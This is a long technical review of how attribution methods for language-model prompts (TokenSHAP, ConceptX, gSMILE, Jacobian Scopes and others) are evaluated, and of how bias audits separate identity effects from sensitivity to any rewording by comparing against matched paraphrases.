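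Random scores should show no gap on average, but here their gap was half as large as TokenSHAP's, so something other than the quality of the scores, perhaps chance, produced it. The paper gives no error range for the difference. Detecting a stray word is also much easier than detecting the influence of "woman", which fits naturally into the sentence.

Their other experiment compared sampled scores with "true Shapley values" calculated from all the versions. The sampled scores were more accurate than the single-deletion result only at sampling ratios of about 0.4 or higher. That ratio requires about 400 queries for a 10-token prompt and more than 400,000 for a 20-token prompt. The researchers don't state which formula produced the true values. If they applied the same difference of averages to every version, the test could not have shown that this formula estimates something other than Shapley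 values. The abstract also reports better alignment with human judgments, but neither experiment collected any.

### ConceptX's words, replacements and targets

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX to address several weaknesses of token-level methods. ConceptX uses the same difference of averages as TokenSHAP, so its scores aren't Shapley values either, but it changes the inputs to the calculation.

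ConceptX scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs. A parsing program finds them, and ConceptX then looks them up in ConceptNet, a large network of related words and ideas. It can score only the words with the most connections, though it usually scores them all. Words such as "the", "is" and "not" always stay in the prompt. Leaving them in saves queries and avoids high scores for uninformative words, but ConceptX also leaves in pronouns, so it would give no score to "His" in the prompt about Dave the lawyer.

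When a content word is absent from a combination, ConceptX can delete it, replace it with a neutral word or replace it with an antonym. GPT-4o mini chooses the neutral words. Its instructions forbid synonyms, yet the published examples include "occurring" for "happening" and "silly" for "dumb". A replacement this close in meaning barely tests the original word's effect, so that word will tend to get a low score. The antonyms come from a database, and if the database has none for a word, ConceptX inserts a random word.

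ConceptX also lets the analyst choose the text that it compares each new answer with:

- The original answer: a word scores highly if the model's answer moves away from this text without it.
- A reference text: for example, a deliberately stereotypical answer written by GPT-4o mini.
- An aspect: a single word such as "woman" or "harmful". A word in the prompt scores highly if it makes the answer more similar to the aspect.

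The comparison uses sentence embeddings, so it depends less on exact wording than TF-IDF does. When Amara and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring words of each prompt, ConceptX preserved the original answer at least as well as TokenSHAP, and clearly better once they kept more than half. At that point ConceptX had usually restored all the content words, while some of the words TokenSHAP had restored were function words.

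### The GenderBias experiment

Amara and colleagues built GenderBias, a set of 240 instructions, to test whether ConceptX can find the cause of a biased answer. Each instruction combines a gender-neutral request, such as "Describe an ideal CEO", with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". (The main text calls the gender sentence a suffix, but the printed examples put it first.) The requests cover areas such as work, public transport, relationships and family. The researchers gave the instructions to Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini and recorded where each method ranked the word "woman" or "man".

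ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of cases on all three models, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than a tenth.

This comparison favours ConceptX because ConceptX ranks fewer words. "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." has eight words, of which at most four are content words. Random scores would put "woman" in the top two at least 50% of the time among the content words, but only 25% of the time among all eight. If the request is instead "Give advice on using public transport safely", the figures are about 29% and 18%. The paper's random baseline scores all the tokens, so it doesn't show how well random scores would do on ConceptX's shorter list. A fairer test would use TokenSHAP's scores to rank only the words that ConceptX also scored.

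TokenSHAP's result is still strange because it is below what random scores would achieve. One likely reason is that other words matter more. The model can't describe a CEO if "CEO" is removed from the prompt, but it can still give much the same description without "woman".

### Whether the gender word should rank high

The experiment treats the gender word as the right answer for every prompt. This makes sense if gender strongly influences every response, but Amara and colleagues acknowledge that strong bias isn't guaranteed in every case. If a model describes the same ideal CEO to a woman and a man, a good method should give "woman" a low score, but GenderBias would count this as a mistake.

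In the paper, the researchers treat a low TokenSHAP ranking for the gender word as a failure of the method. But when ConceptX scores the word lower on GPT-4o mini than on the other models, they take this as a sign that GPT-4o mini is less biased. Without independent evidence of how much gender affected each answer, nobody can tell in either case whether the method failed or the model is less biased.

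Other research suggests that the effect of gender does vary from prompt to prompt. Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, changed only the genders of the people in a set of dilemmas. Some of the models' decisions flipped, mostly where the choice between two values was less clear-cut and where the stakes were higher. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different cues for the same group lead models to behave differently, and recommends testing several cues. GenderBias uses only one, an instruction to play a role.

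GenderBias includes each request with both genders, so it already has what a better test would need. Researchers could sample many answers to each version of a request and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. A good method should rank the gender word high when the sets differ a lot and low when they differ little.

### A target that names the gender

ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was the aspect "woman" or "man" as when it was the original answer. Amara and colleagues chose the aspect to match the gender word in each prompt, so the target already indicated which word the method was supposed to find. This weakens their conclusion that an aspect target uncovers the source of bias more reliably.

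The word "woman" can also get a high score when the model isn't stereotyping anyone. The model might begin its reply with "As a woman, I think an ideal CEO is decisive", and leave out "As a woman" when the prompt no longer mentions a woman. The advice is identical, but the first reply is more similar to the word "woman", which raises that word's score. The stereotypical reference texts have a similar weakness. The one for a female CEO is full of "she" and "her", so any answer that uses those pronouns may be more similar to it, whatever the answer recommends.

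Using a different word from the prompt as the aspect would be an easy check. If "transport" ranks first when it is the aspect as reliably as "woman" does when it is the aspect, the method is mostly detecting that answers repeat words from the prompt. Removing gendered words from the answers before comparing them would also help to distinguish stereotyping from repetition of the prompt.

The aspect target's advantage disappears in the paper's other experiments, which gives some reason for suspicion. In one, the researchers removed the top-scoring word from film reviews and measured how much a separate classifier's sentiment rating changed. With neutral replacements, the change for Mistral-7B was 0.253 with the original answer as the target and 0.227 with the sentiment as the target, and for Gemma-3-4B it was 0.252 and 0.193. In another, they removed the top-scoring word from prompts designed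 to elicit harmful answers from Mistral-7B. The prompts' success rate fell from 46.3% to 28.1% with the original answer as the target, but only to 31.5% with "harmful" as the target. In these tests the target usually wasn't a word in the prompt, so ConceptX had to find the influential word without being given it.

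## How attribution scores are tested

Researchers test attribution scores for five different qualities:

| Quality | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Fidelity | How closely does the surrogate reproduce the model's measured responses to the altered prompts? |
| Faithfulness | Do the scores reflect what in fact drove the model's answer? |
| Plausibility | Do the scores agree with what people think should matter? |
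| Stability | Do the scores stay similar when the prompt changes in an irrelevant way? |
| Consistency | Do the scores stay similar when someone repeats the same analysis? |

An auditor mainly wants faithfulness. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody knows in advance what drove the answer.

A method can do well on the other qualities without being faithful. For example, a method that scores each word by its number of letters is perfectly consistent, because the counts never change, and perfectly stable, because adding a word to the prompt doesn't affect the scores of the others. It may even be plausible, since the words people consider important tend to be longer than "of" and "the". But it never runs the model, so it could be faithful only by luck.

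Fidelity does depend on the model's answers, but it isn't a sufficient test either. The surrogate for the hiring example had an R² of 0.94, yet its score for "woman" didn't show that the penalty applied only to engineers.

Plausibility can be misleading in an audit for bias. Most people think an engineer's gender shouldn't affect her chance of an interview, so they would find a high score on "woman" implausible. Researchers who chose the method with the most plausible scores might therefore pick one that misses discrimination.

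Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. If an extra full stop makes a model rely less on "woman", faithful scores have to change too.

### gSMILE's accuracy and faithfulness

Dehghani and colleagues report results for all of these qualities, but give some of them misleading names. To measure "accuracy", they took ten prompts with variations, marked the words they considered critical, and checked whether gSMILE gave those words higher scores than the rest. This tests plausibility, because the researchers decided which words were correct without checking what influenced the models.

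The main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen keyword scores higher than a randomly chosen non-keyword. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Keyword AUROC | Published benchmark accuracy | Stability (Jaccard index) | Consistency (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.84 | 70.0% | 0.62 | 0.0046 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 68.8% | 0.45 | 0.0663 |
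| Claude 2.1 | 0.88 | 78.5% | 0.44 | 0.0331 |

High AUROC values like these are easy to get on this test. For "What is the meaning of life?", the keywords are "meaning" and "life". Scoring each word by its number of letters gives an AUROC of 0.94, higher than gSMILE's average for any of the three models.

The paper sensibly defines "faithfulness" as giving high scores to the words that drive the output, but it then calculates the correlation between the keyword results and the models' published benchmark accuracy. For the AUROC, this correlation is 0.994.

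The correlation of 0.994 is weak evidence because it is based on only three models, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA have the same AUROC and nearly the same benchmark accuracy, so the result is close to a comparison of two points. The correlations for the two other keyword measures are about 0.80, with p-values of about 0.41. The benchmark figures also come from three different sources, and the one for LLaMA is an average over several tests.

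Even with a hundred models, the correlation wouldn't show whether the high-scoring words caused the answers. A weak model might answer badly because it relies on irrelevant words. A faithful method should highlight those words, which would lower its keyword score.

This test makes more sense in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020), the source of gSMILE's metrics. The researchers trained networks on tasks such as detecting whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. The correct answer depends on known atoms, so they could calculate which atoms should get high scores. To test faithfulness, they deliberately damaged the training data and checked whether attribution accuracy fell along with the network's performance. gSMILE uses hand-picked keywords instead of known atoms, and three unrelated commercial and open models instead of controlled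 damage.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also noticed that attribution accuracy declined late in training, regardless of how well the network performed on new data. So even in their much cleaner setting, a model's accuracy on new data did not reliably indicate how good its explanations were.

### gSMILE's stability and consistency

Dehghani and colleagues measured stability by adding one irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts and comparing the sets of important words before and after. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of five words share three, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. LLaMA scored 0.45 and Claude 0.44, about what we would see if the added token caused two of the five most important words to be replaced. GPT-3.5 was more stable at 0.62, close to the 0.67 for sets that share four of five words.

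This is a serious weakness for an audit, because "woman" could enter or leave the list of important words for no good reason. The paper also describes gSMILE as more stable than LIME and BayLIME, but it reports stability results only for gSMILE.

The added token may not cause all of the instability. The models' answers and gSMILE's choice of altered prompts can both vary between runs, so the sets might differ even for the same prompt. Running the analysis twice on each unchanged prompt would show how much overlap to expect without the token.

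The consistency test ran the analysis ten times, with 64 altered prompts per run, but only for the question "What is the meaning of life?" The standard deviation of the scores was 0.0046 for GPT-3.5, 0.0331 for Claude and 0.0663 for LLaMA. Whether 0.0663 is a lot depends on the size of the scores, which the results table omits. If "meaning" scores 0.80 and "of" scores 0.10, this much variation hardly matters, but if they score 0.15 and 0.10, it could easily reverse their order. GPT-3.5's result is clearly good for this prompt, but one six-word question is weak evidence of how repeatable the scores would be for a job application.

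### Deletion and retention tests

A more direct way to test faithfulness is to remove words from the prompt based on their scores. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the answer changes. A retention test keeps only the highest-scoring words and checks whether the answer stays the same. MExGen's main evaluation was a deletion test.

The two tests can disagree when several words carry the same information. With the model that applies the same penalty for "woman", "she" or both, deleting "woman" while "she" remains changes nothing, so the deletion test suggests that "woman" is irrelevant. But keeping "woman" and deleting "she" preserves the whole penalty, which suggests in the retention test that "woman" is enough on its own.

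A deletion test can also be circular. In the interview request, deleting "woman" gave the word a positive score only because the deletion broke the sentence. Testing that score by deletion would break the sentence again, lower the probability of "yes" by the same amount, and appear to confirm that the word helps the applicant. Deletion tests tend to favour deletion-based methods because they repeat those methods' measurements, including the errors. Using a different edit for the test than for the scores partly avoids this problem.

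Researchers with access to a model's weights can use gradients to calculate attribution scores without deleting any of the prompt. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents three versions of this approach. Semantic Scope uses the model's score for one chosen next word, Fisher Scope uses the whole output distribution, and Temperature Scope uses the model's confidence.

In one study, researchers ran deletion tests on six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The models had to predict the last word of a story passage or of an English translation from German. The researchers replaced the internal representations of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, then combined the falls in the log-probability of the correct word into one figure, where higher is better.

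The best Scope significantly outperformed the best of two older gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but many of the margins were small. On story passages with Llama-3.2 1B, for example, the best Scope scored 1.32, the best older method 1.28, and random choice of tokens 0.26. The comparison also slightly favors the Scopes because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods.

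The clear exception was translation with Gemma-3 4B. An older method called Integrated Gradients scored highest, at 1.34, and Temperature Scope scored lowest of the five methods, at 0.99. Liu and colleagues then repeated the tests using a padding token, a filler that normally carries no content, instead of zeros. This time Temperature Scope scored highest, at 0.48, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.42.

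The type of edit also affected how much the five methods' results differed. On story passages with Gemma-3 1B, the results ranged from 0.69 to 1.67 when the edit used zeros, but were all 0.80 or 0.81 when it used padding.

The repeat supports the paper's overall claim, since a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations. But both tests used the same models, passages and attribution scores, so changing only how tokens were blanked out turned the worst method into the best. A deletion test that uses only one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence for preferring one method over another.

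### Planted cues

Researchers can be more certain of what drove a model's answer if they planted the cause themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to do this for text classifiers. Researchers insert a special token into some training examples and let it determine the label. For example, they might label every review containing a made-up word as positive. They train one model on the modified data and another on the original data, and check that both perform about equally well on ordinary text. A faithful attribution method should then rank the planted token highest for the model trained on the modified data.

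Before looking at any scores, the researchers have to measure this model's accuracy on examples where the token decides the label, to confirm that the model uses the token. GenderBias, which adds a gender sentence to each prompt, does not include this check.

Auditors can't retrain a commercial model, but they could plant a rule in the prompt, such as an instruction to reject every applicant who mentions a particular hobby. They could change the hobby to confirm that the model follows the rule, and then see how each method scores the hobby. A planted rule would still be easier to detect than real bias, because a method that finds a word that decides every answer may miss one that lowers the probability of an interview by 0.05.

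### A password hidden in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated how much each token had contributed to "Yin". They counted only the opening instructions, the hidden sentence and the question as relevant.

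They tested six existing methods. GradNorm and Input × Grad use gradients, AtMan and AT2 use the model's attention (the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on the others), and TDD uses the model's predicted token distributions. The remaining one, TokenSHAP, needs only the text of the answers. The table shows the percentage of the total score that went to irrelevant tokens in Mistral-7B:

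| Method | 1,000-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradNorm | 89.8 | 98.8 |
| Input × Grad | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| TDD | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| TokenSHAP | 84.5 | 96.3 |
| AtMan | 79.8 | 96.9 |
| AT2 | 79.6 | 94.4 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 54.7 | 84.6 |
| Same score for every token | 92.8 | 99.3 |

The results for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were similar, with 95% to 99% of the score going to irrelevant tokens at 10,000 tokens. In one example for AT2, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

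Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), the researchers' own method, searches for the adjustments to the attention each token receives that make the chosen answer most likely. The size of each adjustment is the token's score. ABO did much better than the other methods, but still gave about 85% of the total score to irrelevant tokens in the longest prompts. It includes a penalty for giving high scores to many tokens, which probably helps on a test that measures how concentrated the scores are. Like the other methods here except TokenSHAP, it requires access to the model's internals.

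The lower percentages in long prompts, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse of the existing methods, partly reflect the larger amount of irrelevant text. Relevant tokens made up 7.2% of the shorter prompts and only 0.72% of the longer ones. AT2 gave them 2.8 times the share they would have received if all tokens had scored equally in the shorter prompts, and 7.8 times that share in the longer ones. By this measure, AT2 became better at picking out relevant tokens, but thousands of small scores on irrelevant tokens add up to a large total.

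Some of TokenSHAP's misplaced total may also come from the bonus that its way of averaging gives to every word.

A retention test in the same paper supports this more favourable reading. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long texts and had models answer questions about what was left. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 81.2% of questions correctly using AT2's scores and 79.6% using GradNorm's, almost the same as with only a tenth removed. When half the tokens were removed at random, it answered 45.5% correctly. The rankings were good enough to identify text that the model didn't need, even though most of the total score in the password test was misplaced.

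The differences became much larger when only 5% of the tokens remained. Accuracy was then 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2 and 10.1% with GradNorm. TokenSHAP wasn't part of this test.

Given these results, an auditor with a ten-page application has reason to distrust statements such as "gender accounts for 2% of the total score", because nearly all of that total could be noise on other words. It is safer to check whether "woman" scores clearly higher than words that shouldn't matter, and then to change the word and see whether the model's answer changes.

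### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The tests so far look for errors in particular methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some errors are unavoidable for any method with two properties that sound desirable:

- It is complete, which is another name for efficiency. The scores add up to the whole change in the output, here measured from the average output for a baseline.
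- It is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

An example with invented numbers shows how completeness causes problems. Suppose two hiring models use only years of experience. The applicant has 10 years, and the baseline applicant has 2.

| Years of experience | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
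| 2 (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Experience scores 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 in both models, so the score doesn't show that one more year would help the applicant with Model A but hurt her with Model B. Scores can also differ between models that respond identically to small changes in her experience. If a third model matched Model A exactly around 10 years but gave the baseline applicant 0.80, experience would score −0.20.

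The theorem generalises this. For any two ways that a model might behave near an input, there are models that behave in those two ways and get identical scores. A user who sees only the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at telling them apart. In statistical terms:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Both are worst-case values over all the models considered. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

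The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet the second assumption.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, including those from KernelSHAP. It doesn't cover LIME, gSMILE, single-word deletion or Jacobian Scopes, because none of these is complete. It also doesn't cover TokenSHAP or ConceptX, because their differences of averages don't generally add up to the change in the output, but being outside the theorem doesn't make any of these six methods reliable.

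It also doesn't apply directly to a feature with only two values, such as whether a word is present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same argument would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. The gender word in the interview request is a little like this, since it could be "woman", "man", "person" or something else. A score that compares "woman" with "person" doesn't show how the model treats "man".

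Since the theorem concerns the worst case, real models might be easier to explain. The researchers checked this with small neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on images. None of the experiments used a language model.

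*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion. While the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on models that can behave in complicated ways, *Sum-of-Parts* shows that separate scores for each feature can fail to represent even very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring such features as a group, which is another reason to treat an applicant's name and pronouns as one unit.

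Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question exactly and then querying the model directly. This can require many queries. In their example, detecting whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output takes about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. A question about a few specific words requires checking far fewer cases. To test an identity swap, an auditor only has to compare repeated answers to two versions of the application, without calculating an attribution score.

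## Separating an identity effect from sensitivity to any rewording

Comparing repeated answers to two versions of an application is simpler than calculating attribution scores, but it can still mislead. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Replacing "woman" with "man" changes the wording as well as the gender, so a different answer doesn't show which change caused it.

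Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They left out questions where gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped the patient's gender, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence, changing about as many tokens, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, a difference of about 7 patients. Anyone who saw only the first figure could easily conclude that the model was strongly biased by gender.

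### Compound treatments

Researchers in causal inference call an edit like this a compound treatment, because it changes several things at once. Losing ten kilograms, for example, has no single effect on blood pressure, because people can lose weight through diet, exercise or illness, and each affects blood pressure differently. The effect of a patient's gender on a model's answer is similarly unclear, because an analyst can write "gender: female", change "he" to "she" or change the patient's name, and each edit also changes the text in other ways.

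Even an exact edit, such as replacing one word with another, doesn't show how much of the model's response is due to the gender and how much to the particular words that express it.

Yang and colleagues describe three remedies. An analyst can narrow the question until only one version of the edit fits it, try many versions and check that they agree, or estimate an average effect over the versions used. They use a form of the third, comparing the average effect of the identity edits with that of harmless edits of the same size. *Counter-GAP* (2023) had already applied a related idea to gender bias by subtracting a model's inconsistency within a gender from its inconsistency across genders.

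### Matched paraphrases and fixed sentences

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues measured what fraction of the tokens the identity edit changed. They then had GPT-5.2 reword the original prompt by the same fraction, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. If every attempt missed, they kept the closest one that didn't exceed the target.

The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens in a patient's message about pain when sneezing. The matched paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

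Identity swaps should be compared with paraphrases of similar size because larger rewordings change more answers. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 6% of its judgments about whether patients could manage at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they changed 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of half the prompt would therefore make the swap look harmless.

The second control adds the same irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," to the start of every prompt. This is easier to produce than a paraphrase, but one fixed sentence can't match the size of every identity edit.

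### Testing the difference

The statistical test depends on the measure. Jensen-Shannon and KL divergence give a value for each prompt, so Yang and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's effect from the identity edit's effect on the same prompt:

Δᵢ = d(original, identity edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

t = (mean of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ / √N)

Here d is the divergence for prompt i, and N is the number of prompts. A large positive t is evidence that identity edits change the answers more than other rewordings do. Subtracting within each prompt helps because some cases are close calls, where almost any edit would change the answer.

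Other measures give only one value for the whole dataset. These include the flip rate and two measures of how well a model's answer to one version predicts its answer to the other, mutual information and the phi coefficient. For these, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw N prompts at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the identity edit and the paraphrase. They do this 1,000 times. For the flip rate:

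p = share of draws in which (identity flip rate − paraphrase flip rate) ≤ 0

Each draw keeps a prompt's identity edit and paraphrase together, so the comparison stays paired.

Neither test shows which group benefits. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + error

In this formula, Δᵢ is the log-odds after the identity swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The coefficient β is the average shift towards an answer when the identity is swapped to female.

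Suppose swaps to female change the log-odds by −0.4 on average, and swaps to male change them by +0.6. With equal numbers of each, β is (−0.4 − 0.6)/2 = −0.5. Both kinds of swap also share a shift of +0.1, perhaps because swapped text reads slightly oddly, but this shift cancels out of β. The signed regression therefore separates gender from wording much better than a comparison of sizes does, provided that the swaps run in both directions.

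### Medical decisions

The result for the 8-billion-parameter model on MedQA was not significant (p = 0.27). But for a 70-billion-parameter model, gender swaps flipped 7.4% of answers and paraphrases flipped 6.0% (p = 0.038), and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was also higher for gender swaps (p = 0.016). The paper's abstract omits this result. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the four tests on this dataset. Still, the MedQA results don't support a general claim that gender has no effect beyond rewording.

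The main re-analysis used MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", or adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks. They asked two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, three yes-or-no questions about whether each patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or use resources such as lab tests.

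With five measures, this gave 120 tests against matched paraphrases. Only 5 were significant after correction, all for colourful language on the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant, nor was any gender test against the fixed sentence.

Even the result for colourful language needs some caution. Of the gender paraphrases, 98% were within half a percentage point of their target size. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of paraphrases were that close, and the rest were all too small. This makes colourful language look more influential than it should, although half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target size.

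The figure of 5 in 120 also makes the evidence against a gender effect look stronger than it is. The 120 tests reuse the same 100 patients, and 72 of the tests use flip rate, mutual information or phi, which can miss small effects. On MedQA, the larger model's excess flip rate was 1.4 percentage points. Among 100 patients, that would be one or two changed answers, too few for any test to reliably distinguish from chance.

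### Positive and negative controls

Yang and colleagues checked their method on two changes whose effects they could predict. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The flip rate was 87% for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far above the rates for paraphrases. For the negative control, they kept the question but made the patient one year older, which had almost no effect apart from a borderline result on one of the five measures for the smaller model (p = 0.046).

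The positive control is very easy to pass. A method that detects a flip rate of 87% might still miss one 2 percentage points above the baseline. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a more informative check by planting disparities of several known sizes in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, and confirming that the measured disparities tracked the planted ones. When only the applicants' names differed, none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. That null result is more convincing because the audit had detected the planted disparities.

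Yang and colleagues also ran simulations to compare their measures. They took the Llama models' real log-odds, added random noise to represent general sensitivity, and added further noise to represent the effect of an identity edit. When the extra noise was moderate, Jensen-Shannon and KL divergence usually detected it, while the other three measures detected it little more often than by chance. These three did worst on the question about resources, to which the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients. With almost no variation in the answers, mutual information and phi never detected an effect of any size.

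### Effects with a consistent direction

The clearest gender effect came from Bias-in-Bios, the set of professor and nurse biographies. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two models, on the main set of 4,472 biographies and a separate set of 1,724. For the first three measures, the effect is the difference between gender swaps and paraphrases on the main set.

| Measure | Effect, main set | p, main set | p, smaller set |
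| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | +0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.093 |
| Mutual information | −0.045 | below 0.001 | 0.078 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | +0.004 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Signed regression (β) | −0.524 | far below 10⁻²⁰ | far below 10⁻²⁰ |

An auditor with only the smaller set and the flip rate would have found no significant bias. The regression detects the bias easily because the shifts go in a consistent direction. A fall of about 0.5 in the log-odds would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%, though few biographies started at 50%.

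Yang and colleagues also re-analysed DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. They changed the person from a white 60-year-old man to someone of another gender, race or age, which gave 14 comparisons. Some raw effects were large. With the larger Llama model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, and changing the age to 100 lowered them by 0.72. But on both models, none of the 14 effects differed significantly from the effects of matched paraphrases.

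All of these tests ignored direction. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% in every scenario. Changing the race to Black always raises it to 73%, while paraphrases raise it to 73% half the time and lower it to 27% the other half. Both kinds of edit produce the same divergences, so the tests would find no difference between them, even though only the race change shifts the average probability. Yang and colleagues don't apply the signed regression here because each comparison runs in only one direction, from the white man to someone else. A signed comparison with several paraphrases would still have been informative. Without one, we know that the identity edits didn't change the answers significantly more than paraphrases did, but we don't know whether they favoured particular groups.

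In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models assign urgency levels to emergency patients, using descriptions built from real hospital records with invented names. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer for 11.0% of 9,346 patients when only the gender changed, and for 9.9% when the name changed to another from the same gender and racial group. By flip rate, gender seems to matter barely more than an arbitrary name change.

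When the gender changed, the model treated the female version as less urgent about 630 times and the male version about 400 times, a ratio of 1.57. Changing the name showed no such imbalance, with a ratio of 1.02, although this ratio is harder to interpret when both names belong to the same gender. When the gender and name changed together, the ratio rose to 2.15. For chest pain, the model treated the female version as less urgent in 91 cases and the male version in 10. General sensitivity to wording is very unlikely to produce such a split.

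### Racial differences in pain treatment

Q-Pain is a set of patient descriptions for testing whether models deny pain treatment more often to some groups. The original study found racial differences in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Yang and colleagues repeated the study with 50 patients and 28 comparisons between groups. Five comparisons were significant after correction, and Asian men were again the most disadvantaged group. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect.

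They argue that this casts doubt on whether race caused the differences. It does, but the argument is weaker than the paired test because separate significance tests don't show whether the racial difference exceeded the effect of paraphrasing. Both effects can be significant even when one is much larger.

A regression on three models also compared Black with White patients and Asian with White patients. Only one of the 12 results was significant. With the fixed sentence as the baseline, GPT-2 was less likely to recommend treatment for Asian patients than for White patients (β = −0.087), but with matched paraphrases as the baseline, the difference almost disappeared (β = −0.004).

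This regression lacks the main advantage of the one on biographies. The patient's race changed only from White to another group, so any consistent effect of the paraphrases themselves doesn't cancel out. For example, Qwen3-8B's coefficient for Asian patients was −0.110 against paraphrases and +0.315 against the fixed sentence. Neither was significant, but the apparent direction of the bias depended on which harmless edit the researchers used for comparison.

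### Why resampling is too weak a control

An easier control is to send the unchanged prompt repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. This accounts for variation from random sampling, but not for the model's sensitivity to wording.

Yang and colleagues compared edits with matched paraphrases on MedPerturb, drawing 10 answers to each version of each prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling could explain. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect on any measure when compared with matched paraphrases. These 12 included two gender-swap results for the larger model, which an auditor who controlled only for repeated sampling would have reported as gender effects.

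The two tests differ in more than the control, so the drop from 14 to 2 overstates the difference between them. The resampling test counts answers and checks whether two sets differ at all. In the paraphrase test, two of the five measures use the model's probabilities and the other three use the majority of three answers. An identity edit passes the paraphrase test only if its effect is larger than the paraphrase's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the drop each difference explains.

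With enough resampled answers, even a trivial rewording still becomes statistically significant, because almost any edit changes a model's probabilities slightly. Models with less random variation need fewer answers for this to happen. On the question about managing at home, gender swaps changed the two Llama models' answers by almost the same amount, but only the larger model's result was significant, because its answers varied less between runs.

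DBSA's null hypothesis is that the original and altered prompts have the same output distribution, so a low p-value shows only that the edit changed that distribution. Rauba and colleagues treat a name's high score as undesired reliance on the name. To draw that conclusion, an auditor would also have to know how much the advice changes after a harmless edit of similar size.

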